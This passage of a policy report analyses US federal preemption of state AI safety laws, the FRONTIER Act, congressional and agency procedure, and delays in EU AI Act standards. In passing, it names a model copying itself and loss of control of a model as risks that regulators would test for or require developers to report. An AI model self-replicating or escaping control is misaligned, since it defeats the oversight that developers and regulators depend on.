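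The margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt, because the ban was going to lose once the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The ban failed because enough Republicans refused to support it, not because of conflict between the parties. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they could have kept the ban without a single Democratic vote. The Republicans who refused weren't defying their voters either. In polls commissioned that year by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that campaigned against preemption, more Trump voters opposed overriding state AI laws than supported it.

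House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for over six decades, so this "must-pass" bill can carry measures that would struggle alone. Trump called for a single federal standard in November. About three dozen state attorneys general, again from both parties, objected, as did some Republicans in Congress. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for the measure.

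Trump then acted without Congress, through an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had those laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws but spare, among other things, state rules on child safety.

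An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, pointed out at the time. The order may have discouraged other states, but it didn't stop the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

In March 2026 the White House published the framework it wanted Congress to enact. States would keep their general laws and their powers to protect children, but they could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House considered an inherently interstate matter. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. The plan would therefore have removed most of the states' power over frontier developers while giving the federal government little new power over them.

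### The Great American AI Act

A more serious proposal came on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more members from each party. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

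In return, the proposal offered strong federal rules, meaning rules that require at least outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists requirements for published safety frameworks, incident reports and third-party audits, and a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers. Large frontier developers would also have to hire "independent verification organizations", federally licensed private bodies that would continually assess whether a developer was doing enough about catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the system, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

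The document says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and "preempt" a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. Both words mean that the state rule stops applying. Roll Call noticed that the draft itself does not distinguish between the two. The relevant section of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) is headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development".

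The document also compares the draft to the Clean Air Act, as an example of joint federal and state enforcement. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the new standards. But the draft would have barred states from setting stricter standards, which the Clean Air Act mostly allows.

The draft drew opposition from many sides. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that it turned a floor into a "federal ceiling". His group was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser, a longtime Republican strategist who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed it for the same reason as Carson. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections from industry, labour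 and civil society. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although half of its six sponsors were Democrats.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the proposal the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it. The institute expected resistance from both parties and wanted a similar bill with narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill close to what it had described.

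### The FRONTIER Act

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, is a rewritten part of the June draft. The same six members introduced it on July 23, 2026. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes it as an updated version of the draft's portions on the Commerce Department, with narrower preemption. The parts of the draft about jobs and other subjects were left for separate legislation.

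| | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft, published for comment | Introduced bill, H.R. 9925 |
| State laws it overrides | Those that specifically regulate AI model development | Those that put new duties on developers about transparency, outside checks or incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| End date for the override | Three years after enactment | None |
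| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who runs the system | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Ban on retaliation against whistleblowers | Included | Absent |

The new preemption clause covers fewer subjects but never expires. California's law on training data summaries would probably survive, because its purpose has little to do with catastrophic risk. The clause also leaves in place laws that protect minors, laws on how people use AI, and rules for a state's own purchases. It would override the three frontier safety laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as the clause's targets.

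The wording is less clear than the summary. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the listed areas. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new. The clause also doesn't mention liability or powers to stop a model. Read literally, it would prevent a state from requiring an incident report but let it order a shutdown. A court might find that such an order conflicted with the rest of the federal law.

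The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce clear legal power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the president would lose the freedom to improvise such restrictions.

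In some respects the bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace. It counts loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to a model's weights as reportable incidents, even if nobody is hurt. Under this definition, OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, whereas California's officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report.

These changes won over some of the draft's critics, including the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Leicht, who had urged safety groups to consider a deal on preemption, thought the bill was "actually worth going for". Trahan's office selected these comments, so they are better evidence of who supports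 the bill than of how many people do.

Even supporters of the bill, such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wanted changes. The institute, which promotes outside audits, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready. Its concern is reasonable, because the preemption clause has no delayed start, while the minimum requirements for safety frameworks would not be due until 180 days after enactment. The largest developers would also have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government had licensed one with room for them. If the agency missed its deadlines, developers could have neither state nor federal rules to follow on some points for a long time.

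ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the remaining preemption and said that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The second criticism is slightly too strong, because the bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but an employee who did so would have no special protection against being fired.

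State attorneys general could enforce the bill's reporting and audit duties, but federal suits would take priority, which limits how much this should reassure Democrats who distrust Trump's Justice Department. If the federal attorney general sued first, no state could sue over the same violation until the federal case ended. If a state sued first, a federal suit would pause the state's case. An administration friendly to the defendant could therefore take over a case and settle it cheaply.

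### From September to November 2026

LegiScan still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (*US HB9925*, 2026). That month, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

In October Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which give the federal government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Two days later, Londono replied for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws. This was the main condition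 set by Cato, which is usually hostile to regulation.

On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make the federal rules a minimum standard and keep stronger state laws. Targeted News Service carried the announcement, which said the full text would follow. The same day, Beyer joined Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in publishing a separate outline, which Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

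Supporters of preemption have offered more in exchange for it over time. In May 2025 they offered nothing, and in March 2026 very little. By July 2026 a Republican was sponsoring compulsory audits and an emergency power to stop a model. Trahan's November version would no longer give them the preemption they wanted in return. After her party's gains in the election, she could expect better terms from the new Congress than from the old.

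### One national rule or many experiments

The best argument for a single national rule is that developers sell the same frontier model in every state, so the strictest large state in effect regulates it for the whole country. An Ohio voter who bears part of the cost of a California law has no say in it. The federal government also has information that states lack, such as classified information about biological and nuclear weapons. A developer could reasonably prefer one competent federal inspector to several state agencies that are still hiring their first employees.

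Uniform rules also help smaller companies, at least in principle, because a start-up can't pay lawyers to follow fifty legislatures as OpenAI can. The sponsors use this argument in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), warning of a "patchwork" of state rules. Londono calls a patchwork costly and self-defeating.

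So far, the patchwork on frontier safety consists of only three state laws, which closely resemble each other and exempt start-ups. A company that meets New York's deadline for incident reports will usually meet California's longer one too, and none of the laws forbids what another requires. The patchwork argument is much stronger for AI law as a whole, because state legislatures considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects from hiring to chatbots. Preempting state laws on those subjects is a separate matter, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of them alone.

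In the classic argument for letting states differ, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a "laboratory" and try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. The first part of that argument, that states can try experiments, has held for AI. California tried transparency, Illinois added audits, and Obernolte and Trahan borrowed from both in their federal bill. If the ten-year ban on state AI laws had passed in 2025, neither state experiment would have happened, and the federal bill would probably have been weaker because Congress would have had no working examples to copy.

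State experiments can show what compliance costs, which incidents companies report and whether auditors find anything. They show less about whether a rule prevents catastrophes, because with luck no state will have one and there will be no results to compare. Brandeis's second condition, that an experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country, is also not met, because a mistake by California would affect everyone who uses the models.

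A federal ceiling might stay where Congress first sets it. Congress rarely amends technology laws, while California strengthened its approach within a year of SB 53. A three-year sunset would force Congress to return to the subject, so it is odd that the July bill dropped it. The bill does let the Under Secretary update the minimum requirements for frameworks, which helps if the official chooses to use that power. A federal floor avoids the problem but doesn't give developers uniform rules, which are their main reason to accept a federal law.

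An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides find it so hard to reach a deal. Suppose state laws stand at 4 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. Safety groups expect them to reach 7 within three years, while developers expect them to stay at 4. Developers would dislike a permanent federal law at 6 that overrides state laws, because it is stricter than what they expect without it. Safety groups would also dislike it, because it is weaker than what they expect to get by waiting. Each side would accept the law if it shared the other's forecast, so their optimism can prevent a deal even if neither cares which party gets the credit.

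### How much party conflict explains

Polarisation among voters explains very little of why AI safety laws are hard to pass. Large majorities in both parties favoured safety rules in 2025, and state legislators have passed them by lopsided or unanimous votes. Party matters more among national politicians. Trump opposes regulation and can veto a bill, and few Republicans in Congress want to fight him over it. Democrats have their own reason to be cautious about a federal system. Any system created before 2029 would start under officials Trump appointed, so even a Democrat who wants strict audits may prefer that California run them.

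The dispute over state laws explains more of what happened in 2025 and 2026 than party polarisation does. It split the Republicans when they had the votes to act alone, and it turned safety groups against a draft bill that contained most of the duties they had asked for. Nearly every federal proposal has also been tied to preempting state laws, so a legislator can't easily vote for audits without also voting to override those laws.

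The dispute is partly about federalism, but arguing over who should regulate is often a more respectable way of arguing over how much regulation there should be. Many of the companies that want one national rule would be content with a weak one, and many of the groups that defend state power do so because the states are currently stricter. If Congress were stricter than California, some of these companies and groups would probably switch sides.

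The dispute over state laws also cannot explain why Congress passed no frontier safety statute in 2023 or 2024, when preemption was a minor issue and a Democratic president supported some regulation. Trahan's revision should help to show how much preemption matters now. If it is the main obstacle, a version that keeps stronger state laws should gain support from Democrats and safety groups and lose it from Republicans and developers. If that version gains almost no support, the main obstacle is something else, perhaps Congress's difficulty in passing anything at all.

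## Slow procedure in legislatures and agencies

Congress passes few bills on any subject. In 2023 and 2024 members introduced more than 15,000, and fewer than 300 became law. These numbers overstate the difficulty, because members introduce some bills only to make a point and leaders fold many small ones into large packages. But a bill expires if it doesn't clear every stage within a two-year Congress. If it becomes law, an agency usually has to write detailed rules, which can take longer than passing the bill.

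### From introduction to signature

A new bill goes first to a committee with authority over its subject. Committee members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber at a meeting called a markup. The chair decides whether to hold a markup, and most bills never get one.

No single congressional committee has jurisdiction over AI. In one week of May 2023, panels of the Senate Judiciary, Senate Homeland Security and House Judiciary committees held hearings on it, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). A frontier safety bill could also involve the Senate Commerce Committee if it covers testing standards and the Banking Committee if it covers export controls. Each chair can delay the part of the bill in their area, and few want to hand a prominent subject to a colleague.

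The House has the same rivalry. After Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June 2026, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chair, not Obernolte, for AI legislation. House Democrats' own AI commission rejected the draft and planned to finish a separate framework by the end of the year, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

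In the Senate, a bill that leaves committee needs floor time, which the majority leader controls. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. It also takes days, because opponents can insist on a waiting period and up to 30 hours of further debate, often twice for the same bill. Leaders therefore rarely call up a bill that lacks 60 likely votes, and they may skip a bill that has the votes if a budget deadline is close.

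Unanimous consent avoids these delays, but a single senator's objection blocks it. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek it for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that the companies themselves would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that his idea seemed the only feasible one before the midterm elections.

Elections take up much of the second year of a Congress. By late September, talks between Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled without an agreed bill. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The FRONTIER Act, like any other bill, will expire in early January if it is still unfinished.

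Legislators can avoid the usual wait by attaching a measure to a must-pass bill. Congress created the national AI research programme this way, in a defence bill that became law at the start of 2021. But party leaders negotiate these bills largely in private and tend to drop anything that might endanger the whole package, as they did in December 2025 with a proposal to preempt state AI laws, so this route suits measures that face almost no opposition.

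### The Senate forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to overcome the division between committees. In June 2023 he announced a plan to let Congress regulate AI before it caused serious problems, according to 6abc's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space*.

Schumer and three colleagues held three closed briefings that summer, and he predicted in July that a package would come within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Nine closed forums with executives, academics and campaigners followed in the autumn. In a 31-page road map published in May 2024, the group called for $32 billion of spending on AI innovation and told the committees to prepare legislation in their own areas, according to Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour*. After eleven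 months, the work had returned to the committees that had held hearings before it began, and the next election was six months away.

Bills to put the US AI Safety Institute into law cleared committees in both chambers, as did a bill to give researchers computing power, according to SIIA's *Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024). None became law before that Congress ended. They dealt with research and voluntary standards, so the burden on developers can't explain their failure. Some Republicans thought the institute's remit was too broad, and after the party won the November election, it had good reason to wait for a Congress it controlled.

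Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame Schumer. They argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were needed. The policy centre they run objected to the closed forums at the time. Public hearings might have built some pressure, but the safety institute bills went through the ordinary committee process and still failed, so secrecy explains at most a small part of the failure.

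### The dispute over a new committee

The same problem returned after the November 2026 election, when Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the leadership of the new Democratic majority. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men, complaining that the Senate was acting too slowly and proposing a select committee on AI, a special committee outside the permanent committee system (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and the Office of Senator Gallego had published a similar request.

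Van Hollen, who said the Senate "moves like a glacier", responded by proposing a joint committee of both chambers that would leave oversight of the industry with existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Schumer's office said he was already preparing an agenda with the incoming committee chairs. The three proposals differ mainly in how much they would interfere with those chairs' authority.

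A new committee would save time only if it could write bills and send them to the floor. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can do that, but many select and joint committees only investigate. Giving an AI committee that power would mean taking some of it from chairs whose votes the next leader needs. Without it, the committee might educate senators, as the forums did, but leave the drafting to others. Study can also take years. *Bipartisan bill proposes blue ribbon panel* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023) describes a bill that would have set up a 20-member commission to produce three reports over two years.

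No committee would change the number of votes a bill needs on the Senate floor. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold 56 seats. Even if all 56 voted together, they would need four Republicans to end debate and eleven to override a veto.

### How a popular measure can wait

Compulsory screening of DNA orders has been delayed for years despite very little opposition. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the pieces of a dangerous virus. Screening means checking who the customer is and whether the sequence matches a known pathogen. This matters for AI because a model's instructions for making a virus are much less useful to somebody who can't get the DNA.

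The US government published voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010, and many large suppliers already screen. Many of them would like a law requiring it, since competitors that skip the checks can charge less. A bill to require screening was before Congress in 2023 but expired. Another, introduced in early 2026, had gone more than seven months without a committee markup.

Congress can move much faster than this. In March 2020 it passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief roughly a week after senators introduced the plan. Procedure therefore limits how many bills can advance at once, but doesn't set a minimum time for any one bill. Leaders choose bills that have a deadline or strong public pressure behind them. An early safety law has no deadline, almost by definition. It may now have more public pressure, because 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Hickok and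 Rotenberg called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

### From a statute to an enforceable rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment and considers the comments before issuing a final version. Presidents have also required the White House budget office to review important rules.

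| Step | What happens | Usual or legal time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff write the rule and estimate its costs and benefits | No general limit |
| First White House review | Budget officials and other agencies ask for changes | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Public comment | Anyone can object or send evidence | Usually 30 to 60 days |
| Revision | The agency answers the important comments | No general limit |
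| Second White House review | Officials check the final text | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Publication | Companies prepare to comply | At least 30 days, or 60 for major rules |
| Court challenge | Judges can suspend or cancel the rule | Often a year or more |

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied 16 federal rules in 2009. They took about four years to issue on average, with a range of one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average. These averages may not apply to AI rules, because the 16 rules were only case studies and workplace standards face extra legal requirements.

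The steps with a time limit add up to about 300 days, even with the longer comment period and the longer wait after publication. This is about a fifth of a four-year rulemaking. Most of the time probably goes on drafting, analysis and waiting for officials to prioritize the rule, so a shorter comment period would save little time.

An agency can also withdraw a rule during White House review. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration. The draft had not yet reached the public comment stage.

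### The reporting duty for large training runs

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of powerful AI models. A president can't create such a duty without a statute, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense.

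The legal basis shaped the argument for the rule. In the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, the department reasoned that makers of military equipment would build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, safe and protected against attack. The department said the government also needed to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

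The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the October 2023 executive order on AI. It did not propose a permanent reporting requirement until September 11, more than ten months after the order, and it allowed 30 days for comments. The proposal covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and fast networked clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

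The proposed rule would have required developers to report every quarter on their current work and their plans for the next six months. The reports would have covered security measures and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or copy itself. Officials would have kept the reports confidential. The rule was weak by the standard set earlier because it gave the government no power to stop a release and required no outside audit. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended a channel through which individual employees and outsiders could report voluntarily.

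President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office and 101 days after the comment period closed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as not finalised, and the department never issued a final version. The revocation didn't repeal the Defense Production Act, so the department could in principle have continued with the rule, but nobody in charge wanted it to.

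A faster department probably would not have saved the duty. If the final rule had come out in December 2024, the new Congress could have cancelled it by a simple majority in each chamber, with the president's signature, under a law that covers rules issued late in the previous Congress. The administration could also have declined to enforce it, as it did with Biden's broad rule on chip exports, which the department had already issued. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the chip rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

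One part of the order, its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, survives in the laws of California and New York, which a president can't revoke.

### What public comments add

Comments are supposed to tell an agency what it doesn't know. Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as much research.

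Trade associations complicate the result because they often speak for the same companies, and they cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the formal argument to their associations. If so, the industry's comments as a whole are better supported than one would judge from the companies' comments alone.

The comments also brought in new research quickly. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and fewer than half of those later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. In a fast-moving subject, getting research early is probably worth the lack of review, but officials have to judge much of the evidence themselves.

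It is less clear how much agencies use the comments they receive. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the places where an agency mentioned a comment, it did not change the binding text. Love thinks agencies often answer comments to build a record they can defend in court. But an agency may be right to reject a comment, and the other third of cases suggests that the procedure changes rules fairly often.

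### Too few people who can do the work

To judge a safety test, an agency needs people who could have designed it, and the companies subject to the rule are competing to hire them. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year, while frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that.

The main federal body with this expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't issue binding rules. The Biden administration set it up without a statute, as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 more than 45 technology organisations asked Congress to make the institute permanent, and senators from both parties sponsored a bill to do so, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The bill failed, so the Trump administration could rename the institute and change its aims in 2025 without asking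 Congress. The institute is useful while the administration supports it, but it is a weak foundation for lasting rules.

Congress is also short of technical experts. Its Office of Technology Assessment explained technical subjects to members until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Senator Chris Van Hollen wants to bring the office back. That would help members judge what companies tell them, but it wouldn't give agencies the staff to write or enforce rules.

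More funding can solve part of the problem. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees and used them to hire reviewers, and its reviews have become faster. Frontier AI developers are few and rich enough that modest fees could support a competent office, though critics worry that such funding makes an agency too friendly to the companies that pay. Several recent bills would instead leave much of the checking to private auditors.

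### The defence of slow procedure

Procedure catches mistakes. If a rule required the wrong safety test, a developer's best testers could spend months on it, and a comment from someone who runs such tests might prevent that. A slow process also gives a hearing to people who lose the argument. Ted Lieu, a leader of the House Democrats' AI commission, defended his resistance to the June draft on these grounds, telling Roll Call that in Congress "you have to build a consensus".

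The most practical argument for slow procedure is that a judge can cancel a rule if the agency skipped a required step or failed to explain its decision. An agency that hurries might then have to start again two years later. The first Trump administration lost most of the lawsuits over its attempts to undo regulations, often for such reasons. Careful drafting has mattered even more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

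Procedure can also protect a good rule, because an agency generally has to repeat notice and comment to repeal it. An administration that wants less regulation needs information too. In September 2025, for example, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI.

These arguments make a persuasive case for public comment and written reasons, but a much weaker one for the delay to DNA screening. While a bill waits for a markup, nobody improves it or hears from its opponents.

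### Faster routes

| Route | How fast it can be | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Biden's survey of developers went out in 88 days | The next president can revoke it in a day, and it can't create powers that no statute grants |
| Interim final rule | It can take effect before the agency considers comments | A court may reject the reason for the hurry, and officials can drop the rule almost as quickly |
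| State law | California enacted SB 53 about three months after Scott Wiener expanded it | Congress can override it, and the state can't use federal intelligence or export powers |

An executive order can be fast because few people have to agree to it, but that also means few people have checked it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary review of frontier models in June 2026. Two months later, five Democratic senators wrote that basic questions about how the review worked were still open (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators are the president's political opponents, but a developer deciding when to release a model would want answers to the same questions.

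Interim rules are common, although the official procedure is to publish a proposal first. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies skipped this step for about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010. Agencies normally need a good reason to skip it, but export controls are largely exempt. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used an interim rule to create lists of trusted chip designers and to add reporting duties for some riskier customers. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the department later planned a final version responding to public requests. An interim rule is probably the best model for an urgent frontier safety rule, since companies comply while officials correct the details.

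A fast measure can also serve until Congress passes a statute. Biden's order could have done this for reporting, but it lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress passed no replacement in that time. An agency rule takes four years on average, so even a president who starts one on inauguration day will finish it just as the term ends.

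## Technical standards bodies and the wait for detailed requirements

Even after a rule is final, the companies it covers may not know what they have to do. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It doesn't define an appropriate error rate or explain how to measure one. Technical standards fill such gaps, but private organisations write them, and writing them can take longer than passing the law.

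Since 1985, EU legislators have put only "essential requirements" in a law and left the technical detail to standards. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that this keeps the law neutral between technologies and stops it from going out of date. For AI this is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since a committee can revise a standard without amending the law. But companies have little to work from until the standard exists.

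### From a request to a legal presumption

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For AI the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21. A standard normally goes through seven steps:

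1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline.
2. Experts appointed by the national organisations write a draft in working groups.
3. The national organisations collect public comments on the draft, a stage called the enquiry, and the committee works through them.
4. The national organisations vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks whether the standard covers what the law requires.
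7. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only once it is cited. Suppose an inspector doubts that a hiring program is accurate enough. If its developer followed a cited standard, the law presumes that the program meets the matching requirement, and the inspector has to show that it doesn't. Without a standard, the developer has to justify its own choice of tests, and the inspector has to judge those tests from scratch. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that the developer has to comply with the law in both cases.

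Harmonised standards are voluntary, but doing without one can be expensive. Until 2025 the EU had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties on radio equipment. According to Adam Leon Smith, who built a public tracker of the AI Act's standards, this meant nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an outside assessor instead of checking their own products.

### Two missed deadlines

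The Commission sent JTC 21's parent bodies its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The EU didn't publish the AI Act until July 2024, so the committee had the published text for only the last nine of those 23 months. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, the Commission reviewed all the drafts. It later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

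A new request followed in June 2025. Sources give two different deadlines for it, and the committee missed both. The committee's presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, gives August 2025.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took measures that the *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see them only for final comments. If the public enquiry went well, a standard could skip the formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next version. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026.

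The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management, meaning the procedures by which a company develops, checks and monitors its AI systems. The formal vote closed on June 11, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was three years and five months after the first request.

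The others were still in development that month. The table's list comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July. The later dates come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

| Subject | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Finished; in the Official Journal since October |
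| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Open for comment from May; Germany's consultation closed on November 11 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Open for comment from May; planned publication in January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229, three parts) | Still a draft in July |
| Bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284) | Still drafts in July |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Still a draft in July |

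### Why the standards were late

More than 1,000 experts in five working groups and the national organisations have contributed to JTC 21's work, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Standards bodies work by consensus, so more participants mean more objections to settle. In December 2025 the group writing the risk management standard was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes for the committee.

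The Commission mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. The committee had a thousand experts, but many of them were new to drafting standards, according to its own presentation. An expert in machine learning may not know how to write a clause that an inspector could check. The experts were also spread unevenly, and the newsletter carried an appeal for more help with the standard on datasets.

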